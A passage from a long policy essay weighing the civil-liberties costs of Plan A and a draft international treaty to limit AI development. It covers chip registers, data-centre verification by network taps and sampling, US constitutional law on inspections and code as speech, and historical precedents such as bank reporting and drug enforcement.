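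| Training runs | Plan A | Companies that train models | The size of each run and proof of what code ran | Exceeding an agreed ceiling on capability |
| Training runs | Treaty | Anyone training above 10²² FLOP | All the code and training data | Starting without approval, or exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Remote halt | Both | Operators | Nothing new | Running chips that a government has switched off |
| Consumer chips | Plan A, if needed | Makers of phones and computers | How many they produce | Exceeding a cap on chips that can train AI |

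Under the treaty, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into declared sites. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a registered chip. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. Smaller owners might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

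Most people would never encounter these rules. Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP without permission, and a run of about that size would take sixteen H100s one or two weeks. But the limit on clusters is based on computing capacity, and the draft's definition of an AI chip includes other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Between 40 and 80 RTX 5090 gaming cards would reach the limit, depending on how officials count operations. An animation studio or a large gaming café could own that many.

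Plan A might affect some hobbyists whom the treaty would not. Alexander's summary says that buyers of AI chips must register and gives no minimum number, so someone who bought a single retired server chip might have to register.

The treaty's most intrusive rule on data applies to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer must show officials all its training data, and an American and a Chinese inspector must each approve the run in writing at the site. The data may include medical records or bank details of people who never agreed to an inspection. Scher and colleagues propose logging the inspectors' access and preventing them from copying anything, but the inspectors could still read the data.

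Plan A allows much more AI development than the treaty, so it requires more monitoring of how people use AI. Its companies keep training better models until the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the most gifted humans. Models that good could do dangerous work without further training, so inspectors must monitor their use as well as their training. The treaty freezes training while finished models still seem fairly safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would need "more invasive measures", and give this as a reason to stop early.

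Both designs also accept that some chips will stay hidden. Plan A's forecasters expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly through sales records and the size of the buildings. Scher and colleagues would add electricity monitoring, interviews with data-centre technicians and rewards for whistleblowers, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. A government that insisted on finding every chip would have to search many more private premises than either design calls for.

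### Controlled medicines and the January 2026 chip rules

To support his comparison with Xanax, Alexander points out that a month's supply costs only $14 despite the controls. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent, which the usual yearly fall in prices would soon cancel. His estimate that the rules would move chip-making from the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory annoyance combines three guesses: his own (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th) and the AI model Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). All three guesses imply a large increase for the industry, but they don't measure the effect on anyone outside it.

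When an American pharmacy sells a controlled medicine, it records the sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult, so the controls track individual patients as well as companies. Plan A's chip register would be less intrusive because the buyers are mainly companies. A record of what people ask an AI would be a closer equivalent of the prescription database.

Alexander also argues that the United States adopted similar chip rules in January 2026 and almost nobody complained. By his account, chip-makers must check who their customers are, make sure those customers check their own customers, certify the chips' physical security, and have a third-party laboratory test the chips. They must also obtain promises about the parameters of any model trained on the chips.

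These rules are narrower than his list suggests. They are Commerce Department export regulations that set conditions under which officials will consider licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse such licences. An American company that buys the same chips for a data centre in Ohio does not need a licence of this kind. Alexander mentions that the rules were part of a plan to sell chips to China, but he treats the silence about them as evidence that people should not mind Plan A. Americans may care less about checks on Chinese buyers than about checks on themselves. The rules better support the claim that chip-makers can carry out such checks and stay in business.

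### Who could read what people ask an AI

The blogger 1a3orn thinks the danger to privacy comes from monitoring how people use AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would put nearly all AI in monitored data centres and give governments physical access to the traffic in readable form. In the plan's scenario, most of the economy runs on AI by then. People would use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so whoever could read the traffic could read almost everything important.

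Plan A promises consumers "zero data retention", meaning that companies would not store what people type, but 1a3orn calls this promise "a hope, which is not a plan". According to 1a3orn, the plan caps the service at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and a weaker, probabilistic version at 100 million, while a further 100 billion could run with no such promise. If all three allowances were fully used, about a millionth of the world's AI computing would have the strong guarantee and a thousandth would have the weak one. The plan also has elaborate ways for each country to punish the other for cheating on the chip deal, but nothing comparable for a government that starts keeping its own citizens' conversations.

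One of Plan A's creators replied that the plan would still work with much more zero-retention computing. They also argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did. The offer to expand the guarantee answers the complaint about the caps, but it doesn't explain who would make a government honour the guarantee. The creator also conceded that the two countries could adopt the plan and later drop its privacy rules.

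Alexander answers that AI companies already read conversations. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the authorities about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chatbots are private today, but a customer who dislikes OpenAI's policy can use another company or run an open-weight model at home. Plan A would gradually make home models obsolete.

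### Checking a data centre without reading its work

This objection would be much weaker if inspectors could check what chips were doing without learning what anyone had typed. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for training. Each data-centre chip would occasionally log a short digital fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random, ask the developer to show which run had produced each fingerprint, and repeat short stretches of that run to see whether the results matched.

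Random sampling works because a large training run occupies many chips. If a hidden run used 5 per cent of a company's chips and inspectors sampled 100, the chance of missing it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The inspectors would not need to look at the other chips or keep a copy of any model.

Later designs extended this idea to more kinds of claim. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a job used, or let auditors test a model without receiving its parameters. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests that a developer could use such hardware to prove that a model had passed certain safety tests. Both proposals depend on chips that their owners cannot tamper with, but Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have flaws that would allow tampering.

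*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore puts the recording equipment outside the chips. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A tap on the network cables copies the traffic that enters and leaves a rack of chips.
2. The system stores a fingerprint of each record, so that the operator cannot change the record later.
3. The inspectors pick a small random sample of the records.
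4. A computer with no outside connection repeats the sampled work and reports whether the results match.

If inspectors check a fraction *p* of the records and an operator falsifies *n* of them, the chance that the inspectors miss every false record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they check one record in a thousand, an operator who falsified 5,000 would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Disguising a large training run as ordinary use would require far more than 5,000 false records.

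The privacy of this design depends on how much information can leak out of the checking computer. If engineers limited its output to 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, would take about 250 years. Stealing a 1,000-character message that someone had sent to a doctor's chatbot would take eight seconds. A limit that protects a company's model very well would therefore do little to protect an individual's secrets, unless the computer could send only a yes or a no.

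A zero-knowledge proof is a stronger cryptographic tool, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced a given answer while keeping the question secret. But producing the proof can take a million times as much computing as producing the answer, so the design keeps this method in reserve.

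Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables without reading the traffic, so they would learn nothing about what anyone typed. Scher and colleagues point out that, with today's methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update for a trillion-parameter model. The limit would be less effective against methods that send updates rarely, such as DiLoCo, or that compress them. A hundredfold compression would cut the 28 hours to about 17 minutes.

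The designs above mostly detect whether a data centre is training a large model or running an approved one. That is easier than singling out the excessively risky uses of chips, which thedavidsj concluded probably no mechanism can do. The designs can't detect whether a customer of the approved model is designing a vaccine or a weapon, because someone, or some program, would have to read the customer's request. So thedavidsj could be right about dangerous uses even if the engineers are right about training, and that would be a bigger problem for Plan A than for the treaty.

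Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system of this kind in a large data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with splitting the light in optical cables and with manufacturing taps that can keep up with the traffic, and calls for a first demonstration in data centres that only run finished models. Some designs also periodically erase a rack's memory to stop an operator from building up a secret model there. When the engineering firm Amodo Design tried this, the erasure apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

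*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the work will take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built equipment. Scher and colleagues cite two to five years for chips that could resist a government secretly trying to cheat. Until the equipment is ready, they would keep inspectors in data centres continuously or switch the chips off. A treaty signed before then would therefore begin with its most intrusive form of inspection.

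### Locks on home computers

Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Plan A would act on consumer hardware only if production were heading towards double today's level. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade allowances, or have the chips redesigned so they could not train AI. He expects a brief tax at worst, after which the redesigned chips would not be subject to limits.

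Some of his readers feared the redesigned chips more than the tax. One had built a home computer from cheap old server parts and did not want a machine that restricted what its owner could run. Others asked how such a chip could work, since graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding grids of numbers. A defender of the plan replied that the law could restrict only chips optimised for AI, with a wide margin between those and the chips it allowed.

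Manufacturers have a history of designing chips to fall just within such limits. In October 2022, American export rules capped the communication speed of chips sold to China. Nvidia then sold versions there that stayed just below the cap, and officials tightened the rules a year later. If the same happened with home computers, the restricted category would probably expand towards ordinary gaming cards.

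Code signing is the usual way to lock a chip. The manufacturer stores a cryptographic key in the chip, and when the chip starts, it checks that its controlling software carries a matching signature. The chip can do this without reporting anything to anyone, so code signing need not involve surveillance. But it limits the owner's freedom, because whoever issues the signatures decides what the chip can do.

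Requiring a signature on the controlling software would not stop anyone from training a model, because approved general-purpose software can train whatever its user wants. A regulator could require a signature on every program, but students would then need approval for each homework exercise. Alternatively, the controlling software could be designed to detect training and slow it down.

In 2021, Nvidia made a gaming card that halved its own speed if it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had fully defeated it on most of the affected cards. AI training is harder to tell apart from other work than mining, which has a distinctive pattern of memory use. A similar lock on training would probably either slow some graphics and scientific software too or be easier to evade.

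Habryka's code-signing rule would avoid some of these problems if it exempted gaming cards, because most owners of data-centre chips are companies with staff who can deal with a regulator.

### Inspections and records under US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace against the owner's wishes. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), however, officials may inspect a business in a closely regulated industry without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, surprise visits are necessary, and the law limits when, where and how the inspectors may search.

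AI data centres might not qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although cities had long licensed them, and AI data centres have much less history of regulation. A court could still decide that the danger justifies adding a fifth industry, but legislators would be unwise to count on it.

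Getting an administrative warrant for a routine visit is not very burdensome for the government. Inspectors must show that the site falls under a neutral inspection plan, but they don't need evidence of a crime. Congress used this kind of warrant in 1998 when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Under that law, officials must get an administrative warrant if a company refuses a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, they must show probable cause. A similar AI law would make it easy to visit declared data centres but harder to enter a warehouse that a foreign government merely found suspicious. None of these rules for inspecting businesses would let inspectors enter a home to count graphics cards without a warrant.

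Requiring records of chip sales would be easier to defend in court. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks keep records of customers' transactions and report domestic cash payments over $10,000. The Court reasoned that keeping the records was not a search, since officials still needed legal process to see them. A single H100 costs about three times that reporting threshold. A duty to report who buys such chips looks very similar, and most of the buyers would be companies, which have weaker privacy claims than a bank's individual customers.

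The Court did not, however, decide whether the reports violated customers' own rights, because none of the customers who sued had shown that the reporting rule affected them. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions, since payments can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been, but the location of a chip in a data centre reveals nothing comparable about anyone's life.

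A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over a customer's messages. A judge could easily treat chatbot conversations the same way. So existing law probably supports the register and could allow the inspections, but the taps that worry 1a3orn would be vulnerable to legal challenge if officials could read the traffic. Chinese data centres would have the same taps, and Chinese citizens could not rely on any of these rulings.

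Controls on chips also raise a separate property-rights problem, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The treaty leaves chips in private ownership, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use compulsory purchase where it had to centralise them. Buying 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide at $30,000 each would cost $450 billion, but buying only the small clusters that have to move would cost far less.

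### The ban on new open-weight models

From 2030, Plan A would stop large companies from training new open-weight models. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but says it is unrelated to surveillance. Officials would enforce the ban against a few companies already under inspection. Existing open-weight models would keep working, and nobody would search private computers for them.

People would lose the ability to run and alter current models on their own terms. A hospital can now keep patients' questions on its own machines, and a researcher can study the internal workings of an open-weight model. After the ban, they could do this only with models that became more outdated each year. The loss would be greatest for people who need privacy from the companies or governments that run the data centres.

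Alexander doubts that many such open models would exist in 2030 even without a ban. The latest ones already cost more than $100 million to train, and he asks whether a company would spend $10 billion on a model and then give it away. If he is right, a ban would be nearly harmless but also nearly unnecessary. Open models also can't be safeguarded the way a company's private model can, because anyone who has the parameters can remove the safeguards. This is the better reason for a ban, though it applies only to models capable enough to be dangerous.

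In exchange, Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough chips could build an equivalent. Its forecasters expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. That would make it harder for one government to censor everyone's AI, but it would do little for the hospital or the researcher, who can't use the published research without a data centre. Alexander himself is less optimistic, because a government could pass the ban without the duty to publish.

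American courts might also object to the ban. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but the ruling may not extend to model parameters, which people don't write and can't read. In the same reply to 1a3orn, one of Plan A's backers said that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban, so they may not need to defend it in court.

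## What limits on algorithm research would intrude on

Chips are expensive and only a few factories can make them, but someone can explain an algorithm in a few pages. In 2017, eight researchers at Google described the transformer in a single paper. They trained their larger translation model on one machine with eight chips in three and a half days. That took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in about 13 hours.

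An inspector who counts chips would not notice research on that scale. To stop it, a government would have to restrict what people write, teach or try out on modest hardware, and it would have to succeed almost every time. If officials miss one paper that describes a much cheaper way to train AI, anyone can copy it and nobody can take it back. Chip controls leave more room for error, because inspectors who miss 1 per cent of the world's chips still control the other 99 per cent.

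### The research ban in the MIRI draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted restricts four kinds of research:

1. methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
2. methods for training on scattered machines outside monitored sites, or for evading the limits on training runs;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

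An international office with a representative from each member country would classify this research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which would have to stop. Member governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. The office could change the categories as the field developed, and would tell researchers who asked whether a project was allowed. Each country would have its own agency, which would keep in touch with people working near the boundary of these categories and give them a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

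The draft does not restrict research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. But researchers often can't tell in advance whether a method will be useful only for its intended application. The transformer paper was mainly about translating English into German and French, so it might have looked like permitted research until people found that the design worked for many other tasks. Safety research has the same problem. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer, and OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT a useful product.

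Few people would have to change jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a leading model. Chip companies employ around a million people, but perhaps only a few thousand are crucial to the research.

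Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with funding and publication, since most researchers want lawful, paid work. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as the United States did when it hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, far less than the $450 billion it would take to buy the world's AI chips. This would not intrude on researchers who took the money, but anyone who refused it could continue the research.

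### Plan A's duty to publish

Plan A would require laboratories to publish their algorithms, whereas the treaty would forbid anyone to publish the most important new ones. One of Plan A's creators argues that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. Secrecy would also leave the best methods with a few companies and governments, which could use them in hidden projects. Publication would at least let outsiders know what was possible, though it wouldn't prevent such projects.

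One reader of the plan objected that AI has advanced so quickly because researchers shared their discoveries freely, and that a duty to publish would give everyone access to any method efficient enough for ordinary computers. The reader wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, who would face criminal penalties for sharing it.

Plan A would slow algorithm research by other means and let AI improve mainly through additional chips, which inspectors can count. The duty to publish might help slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals will get for free. But if a laboratory made a dangerous discovery anyway, the plan would need an exception to the duty to publish.

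A duty to publish would also intrude, though more on companies' property than on anyone's speech. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it promised to keep. The Court was less sympathetic to companies that had handed over data knowing the government might disclose it. Congress could therefore reduce the legal risk by making publication a known condition of a licence, at least for methods that companies developed afterwards.

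### Code as speech

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's parameters, because people write the algorithms and discuss them with one another. They also find that no federal agency currently has the power to classify AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law to allow it.

The closest precedent for code is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence. A federal appeals court held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before publication, because it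 gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little recourse to the courts. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Later courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

The appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) also protected source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed.

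A ban on posting a ready-made training program would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on a paper explaining how the program works. But the paper may be all a competent engineer needs to recreate the program, especially now that AI models can write much of the code.

### Secrets from birth, patents and exports

A court has blocked publication once under the Atomic Energy Act's rule that certain information is secret from the moment it is created. The rule covers "restricted data", which includes weapon design, the production of bomb material and the use of that material for energy. In 1979, The Progressive magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had worked out without access to classified documents. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge barred publication, although he thought the article was probably not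 a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb would also take a large industry and many skilled people. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Mark and Scher expect courts to judge a similar rule on AI by a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They doubt that a speculative danger would meet this standard, and wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown to cause such damage. Officials can now cite the later Hugging Face attack as a concrete example, but it did little damage and no particular paper caused it.

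The standard also fits AI research badly because progress can come in many small steps. If each new paper cut the computing power needed for training by 20 per cent, a judge would be unlikely to find that any one of them threatened irreparable damage. Yet 55 such papers, if their savings combined fully, would cut it more than 200,000-fold, enough to bring a training run the size of Grok 4's within reach of one gaming card. A government could therefore win a case about a single major breakthrough and still be unable to stop the gradual progress that weakens chip controls over time.

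Patent law has a weaker form of secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. More than 5,000 such orders are in force, and Scher and colleagues note that officials have placed hundreds on cryptography over the decades. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order for an encryption device, but the government withdrew the order after protests. The law applies only to patent applicants, so an AI researcher can still post a training method online without applying, and a company can keep it as a trade secret.

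Export rules reach further into companies. If an American firm shows controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country (a "deemed export"), and the firm may need a licence. These rules generally exempt information that the owner publishes openly, so as written they could stop a company from telling one foreign engineer about a training method but not from publishing it. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP used a similar gap to export its source code legally in printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

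### Funding conditions and large experiments

A condition on research grants would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on publication. The government doesn't have to pay for work it considers dangerous, and it can require secrecy in its own contracts. But it generally can't use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme, as the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). The larger problem is that private companies pay for most of the leading AI research, so a funding condition would mainly affect universities.

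A rule on large experiments would reach those companies, restricting what they do with chips but leaving them free to describe their ideas. A licence for AI experiments above a certain size would be similar to the registration already required of American laboratories before they keep anthrax and certain other pathogens. Courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a right to do research. Mark and Scher think that even if judges treated AI licensing as a restraint on speech, it could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify any refusal.

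Such rules would be hard to keep up to date. Mark and Scher write that an important federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and then up to another 90 days in review. These steps can take eight months in total, not counting the time officials need to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this process. Officials could then respond faster to new methods, but researchers would have less chance to object before a new definition made their work illegal.

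### Biologists and physicists who held back

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists appear to have complied, although no law required it. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, they agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions but to keep ruling out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

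The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments held almost entirely because biologists consented to it, though funding conditions played a larger part afterwards. The biologists were giving up only a few experiments, which they expected to resume soon, and there was not yet a recombinant DNA industry with investors to satisfy. An AI research ban might last for decades and would take away what some of the world's most valuable companies sell.

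Attempts to limit publication on dangerous pathogens relied on requests, money and law. In late 2011, an American advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to withhold details from two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The board had no power to enforce its request. In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily began a planned 60-day pause on such experiments, which lasted about a year. The board changed its mind in March, and both journals published the papers that spring and summer.

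In the same dispute, the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence, so the law delayed the paper without suppressing it. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for new experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. The pause held back the experiments themselves, at least in laboratories that depended on federal grants, whereas voluntary restraint had delayed publication for months.

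Nuclear secrecy also began voluntarily. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish research that might lead to a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its results. After war broke out in Europe, physicists in the United States withheld important papers. An official history that Mark and Scher quote gives the example of a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this slowed Germany, but the case suggests that withholding one result can matter when few teams can reproduce it.

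Stopping publication can also alert rivals to the research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If leading AI laboratories all stopped publishing on one topic, their rivals could draw a similar conclusion.

Secrecy in nuclear research became compulsory with the wartime Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, still tested a bomb in 1949. Mark and Scher suggest that legal secrecy may have helped to keep nuclear weapons from non-state groups, since there are no widely publicised reports of one having them. The difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium probably mattered more. For AI, chip controls would have to create a similar barrier, which would last only as long as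 the controls did.

### Whether stopping industry would be enough

If Habryka is right that curbing industrial investment would be enough, most of the difficult questions about speech need not arise.

The history of AI methods only partly supports him. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. Only very tight caps on computing power would have slowed progress dramatically, so the paper recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal limits.

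A more recent case shows that an individual can help develop a method that companies use to train large models. In late 2024, the programmer Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon, a new way to adjust a model's parameters during training. They developed it in an informal competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then reported that Muon roughly halved the computing power needed for training, and used a version of it to train a model with a trillion parameters.

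These examples show that many discoveries could still be made under a limit on the size of experiments. They are weaker evidence against Habryka, because he wants to stop the investment as well. Google employed the inventors of the transformer, and Moonshot paid for the tests that showed Muon worked at scale. The 36 innovations were also selected, since the catalogue includes only ideas that Meta or DeepSeek later adopted. Without companies to run large tests, independent researchers would find it much harder to tell which of their ideas worked at scale.

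That protection disappears in the most important case, a method that could train a dangerous model on one home computer, because its inventor could test it at home without a company's help.

The number of independent researchers is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in 2025. If one in a thousand could make a useful advance, there would be 8,000 independent researchers, more than the 5,000 at the top companies. But they would work unpaid, often alone and in their spare time. If each contributed a tenth as much as a company researcher, stopping company research would still remove about 86 per cent of the combined effort. AI could raise the independent share considerably, since the treaty would let existing models keep running and hobbyists could use them to write code and run experiments.

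Stopping industrial research would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress a great deal, and a government could do it mostly through rules on companies' spending, hiring and use of chips. These rules would not reliably prevent a rare discovery by someone working alone. To reduce that risk much further, officials would have to restrict what individuals study and publish. American courts would resist such restrictions most strongly before a discovery, when the government could describe the danger only in general terms.

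## Whether limited controls would stay limited

American courts might strike down the harshest limits on research, but a government is unlikely to start with those. A stronger version of the civil-liberties objection is that the first rules on chips would be mild, but later governments could expand them or put them to other uses. A chip register needs an agency to run it, inspectors with a right of entry and a legal definition of an AI chip. A later government could widen the definition, send the inspectors to new places or use the records for another purpose. Chau, for example, fears that officials would use AI companies to censor people.

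The prediction holds only if someone in power wants to extend the controls, if courts, legislators and the public fail to stop it, and if the extension is hard to undo. A toy calculation shows how much the chance of reversal matters. Suppose a mild rule has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming intrusive. If legislators then have a 1 per cent chance each year of cutting it back, the rule will be intrusive about 83 per cent of the time in the long run. If they have a 20 per cent chance each year, it will be intrusive only 20 per cent of the time. At the same 5 per cent annual risk, a rule that lasted five years would have a 23 per cent chance of becoming intrusive at some point, and one that lasted thirty years would have a 79 per cent chance. The objection is therefore stronger against the decades that Habryka wants than against a short delay.

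AI controls can grow even if everyone acts in good faith, because a compute limit stops working unless officials keep lowering it as algorithms improve.

### Bank reports since 1970

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the US Treasury require reports that would help criminal investigators. The Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. Adjusting the threshold would have cut reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. Inflation therefore widened the rule's reach without a vote. Officials also extended reporting deliberately, applying it to casinos in 1985, requiring banks to total each customer's daily cash transactions from 1987, and adding a separate duty to report suspicious activity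 in the 1990s.

A limit on computing power would likewise become stricter as chips got cheaper. If the price of chip performance keeps falling by 30 per cent a year, the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, will apply to a $14,000 machine by 2035.

Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law-enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them in the government's main portal, though nine federal agencies can copy the data into their own systems. The reports are useful to some investigators, since the IRS, the federal tax agency, says its criminal division uses bank filings in nearly all its investigations. But the government also holds records on many people whom no investigator ever looks up.

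The Treasury is still finding new uses for the bank rules. In November 2026 it proposed to state explicitly that banks may ask about the immigration and employment status of a business customer's owners, though it would not require them to, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

Yet financial reporting requirements have also shrunk. The same month, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports. In August the Treasury had permanently exempted American companies from a duty to report their owners, and it plans to delete the data already supplied. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes that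 the underlying law remains, so a later administration could bring the duty back. Businesses that pay to comply with such rules have a reason to lobby against them, and chip-makers would have the same reason to lobby against compute controls.

### Drug raids and meat inspection

American drug law began with something much like a chip register. The Harrison Act of 1914 required importers, manufacturers, doctors and pharmacists who handled opium or coca products to register, pay a small tax and keep records. It let doctors prescribe these drugs in the course of their professional practice. The Treasury decided that professional practice did not include supplying an addict merely to maintain the addiction, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Webb v. United States* (1919). Within five years, officials and judges had largely turned a record-keeping law into a prohibition.

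Police then had to search people's homes for drugs. In 1970 Congress let federal drug agents enter without knocking. It repealed that law in 1974, but courts and states continued to allow such raids. The criminologist Peter Kraska estimated that police paramilitary units went out about 3,000 times a year in the early 1980s and about 40,000 times a year by 2001, mostly to search for drugs. Police made about 580,000 drug arrests in 1980 and nearly 1.9 million in 2006.

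Meat inspection has stayed much narrower. Federal inspectors have worked inside private slaughterhouses since 1906, and they now cover more than 6,000 plants. In 1967 Congress extended the law to plants that sell only within one state, and in 2008 it added catfish. But inspectors still do not visit home kitchens, and people may slaughter their own animals for their household without inspection.

Meat inspection and drug enforcement seem to differ mainly in the motive for policing individuals. Meat from someone's own cow endangers few other people, whereas a drug ban achieves little unless police reach individual sellers and users. Chip controls resemble meat inspection as long as only large clusters are dangerous, but they would start to resemble drug enforcement once a gaming computer was powerful enough to be dangerous.

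Astral Codex Ten gives controlled medicines as an example of mild regulation, but they fall somewhere between the two. California began collecting prescription records centrally in 1939, and by 2021 every state had authorised a prescription database.

### Telephone records until 2015

Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the agency relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted that nearly everyone's records were relevant, and more than a dozen of its judges approved the programme. Section 215 was due to expire, but Congress repeatedly extended it while the public knew nothing about the bulk collection.

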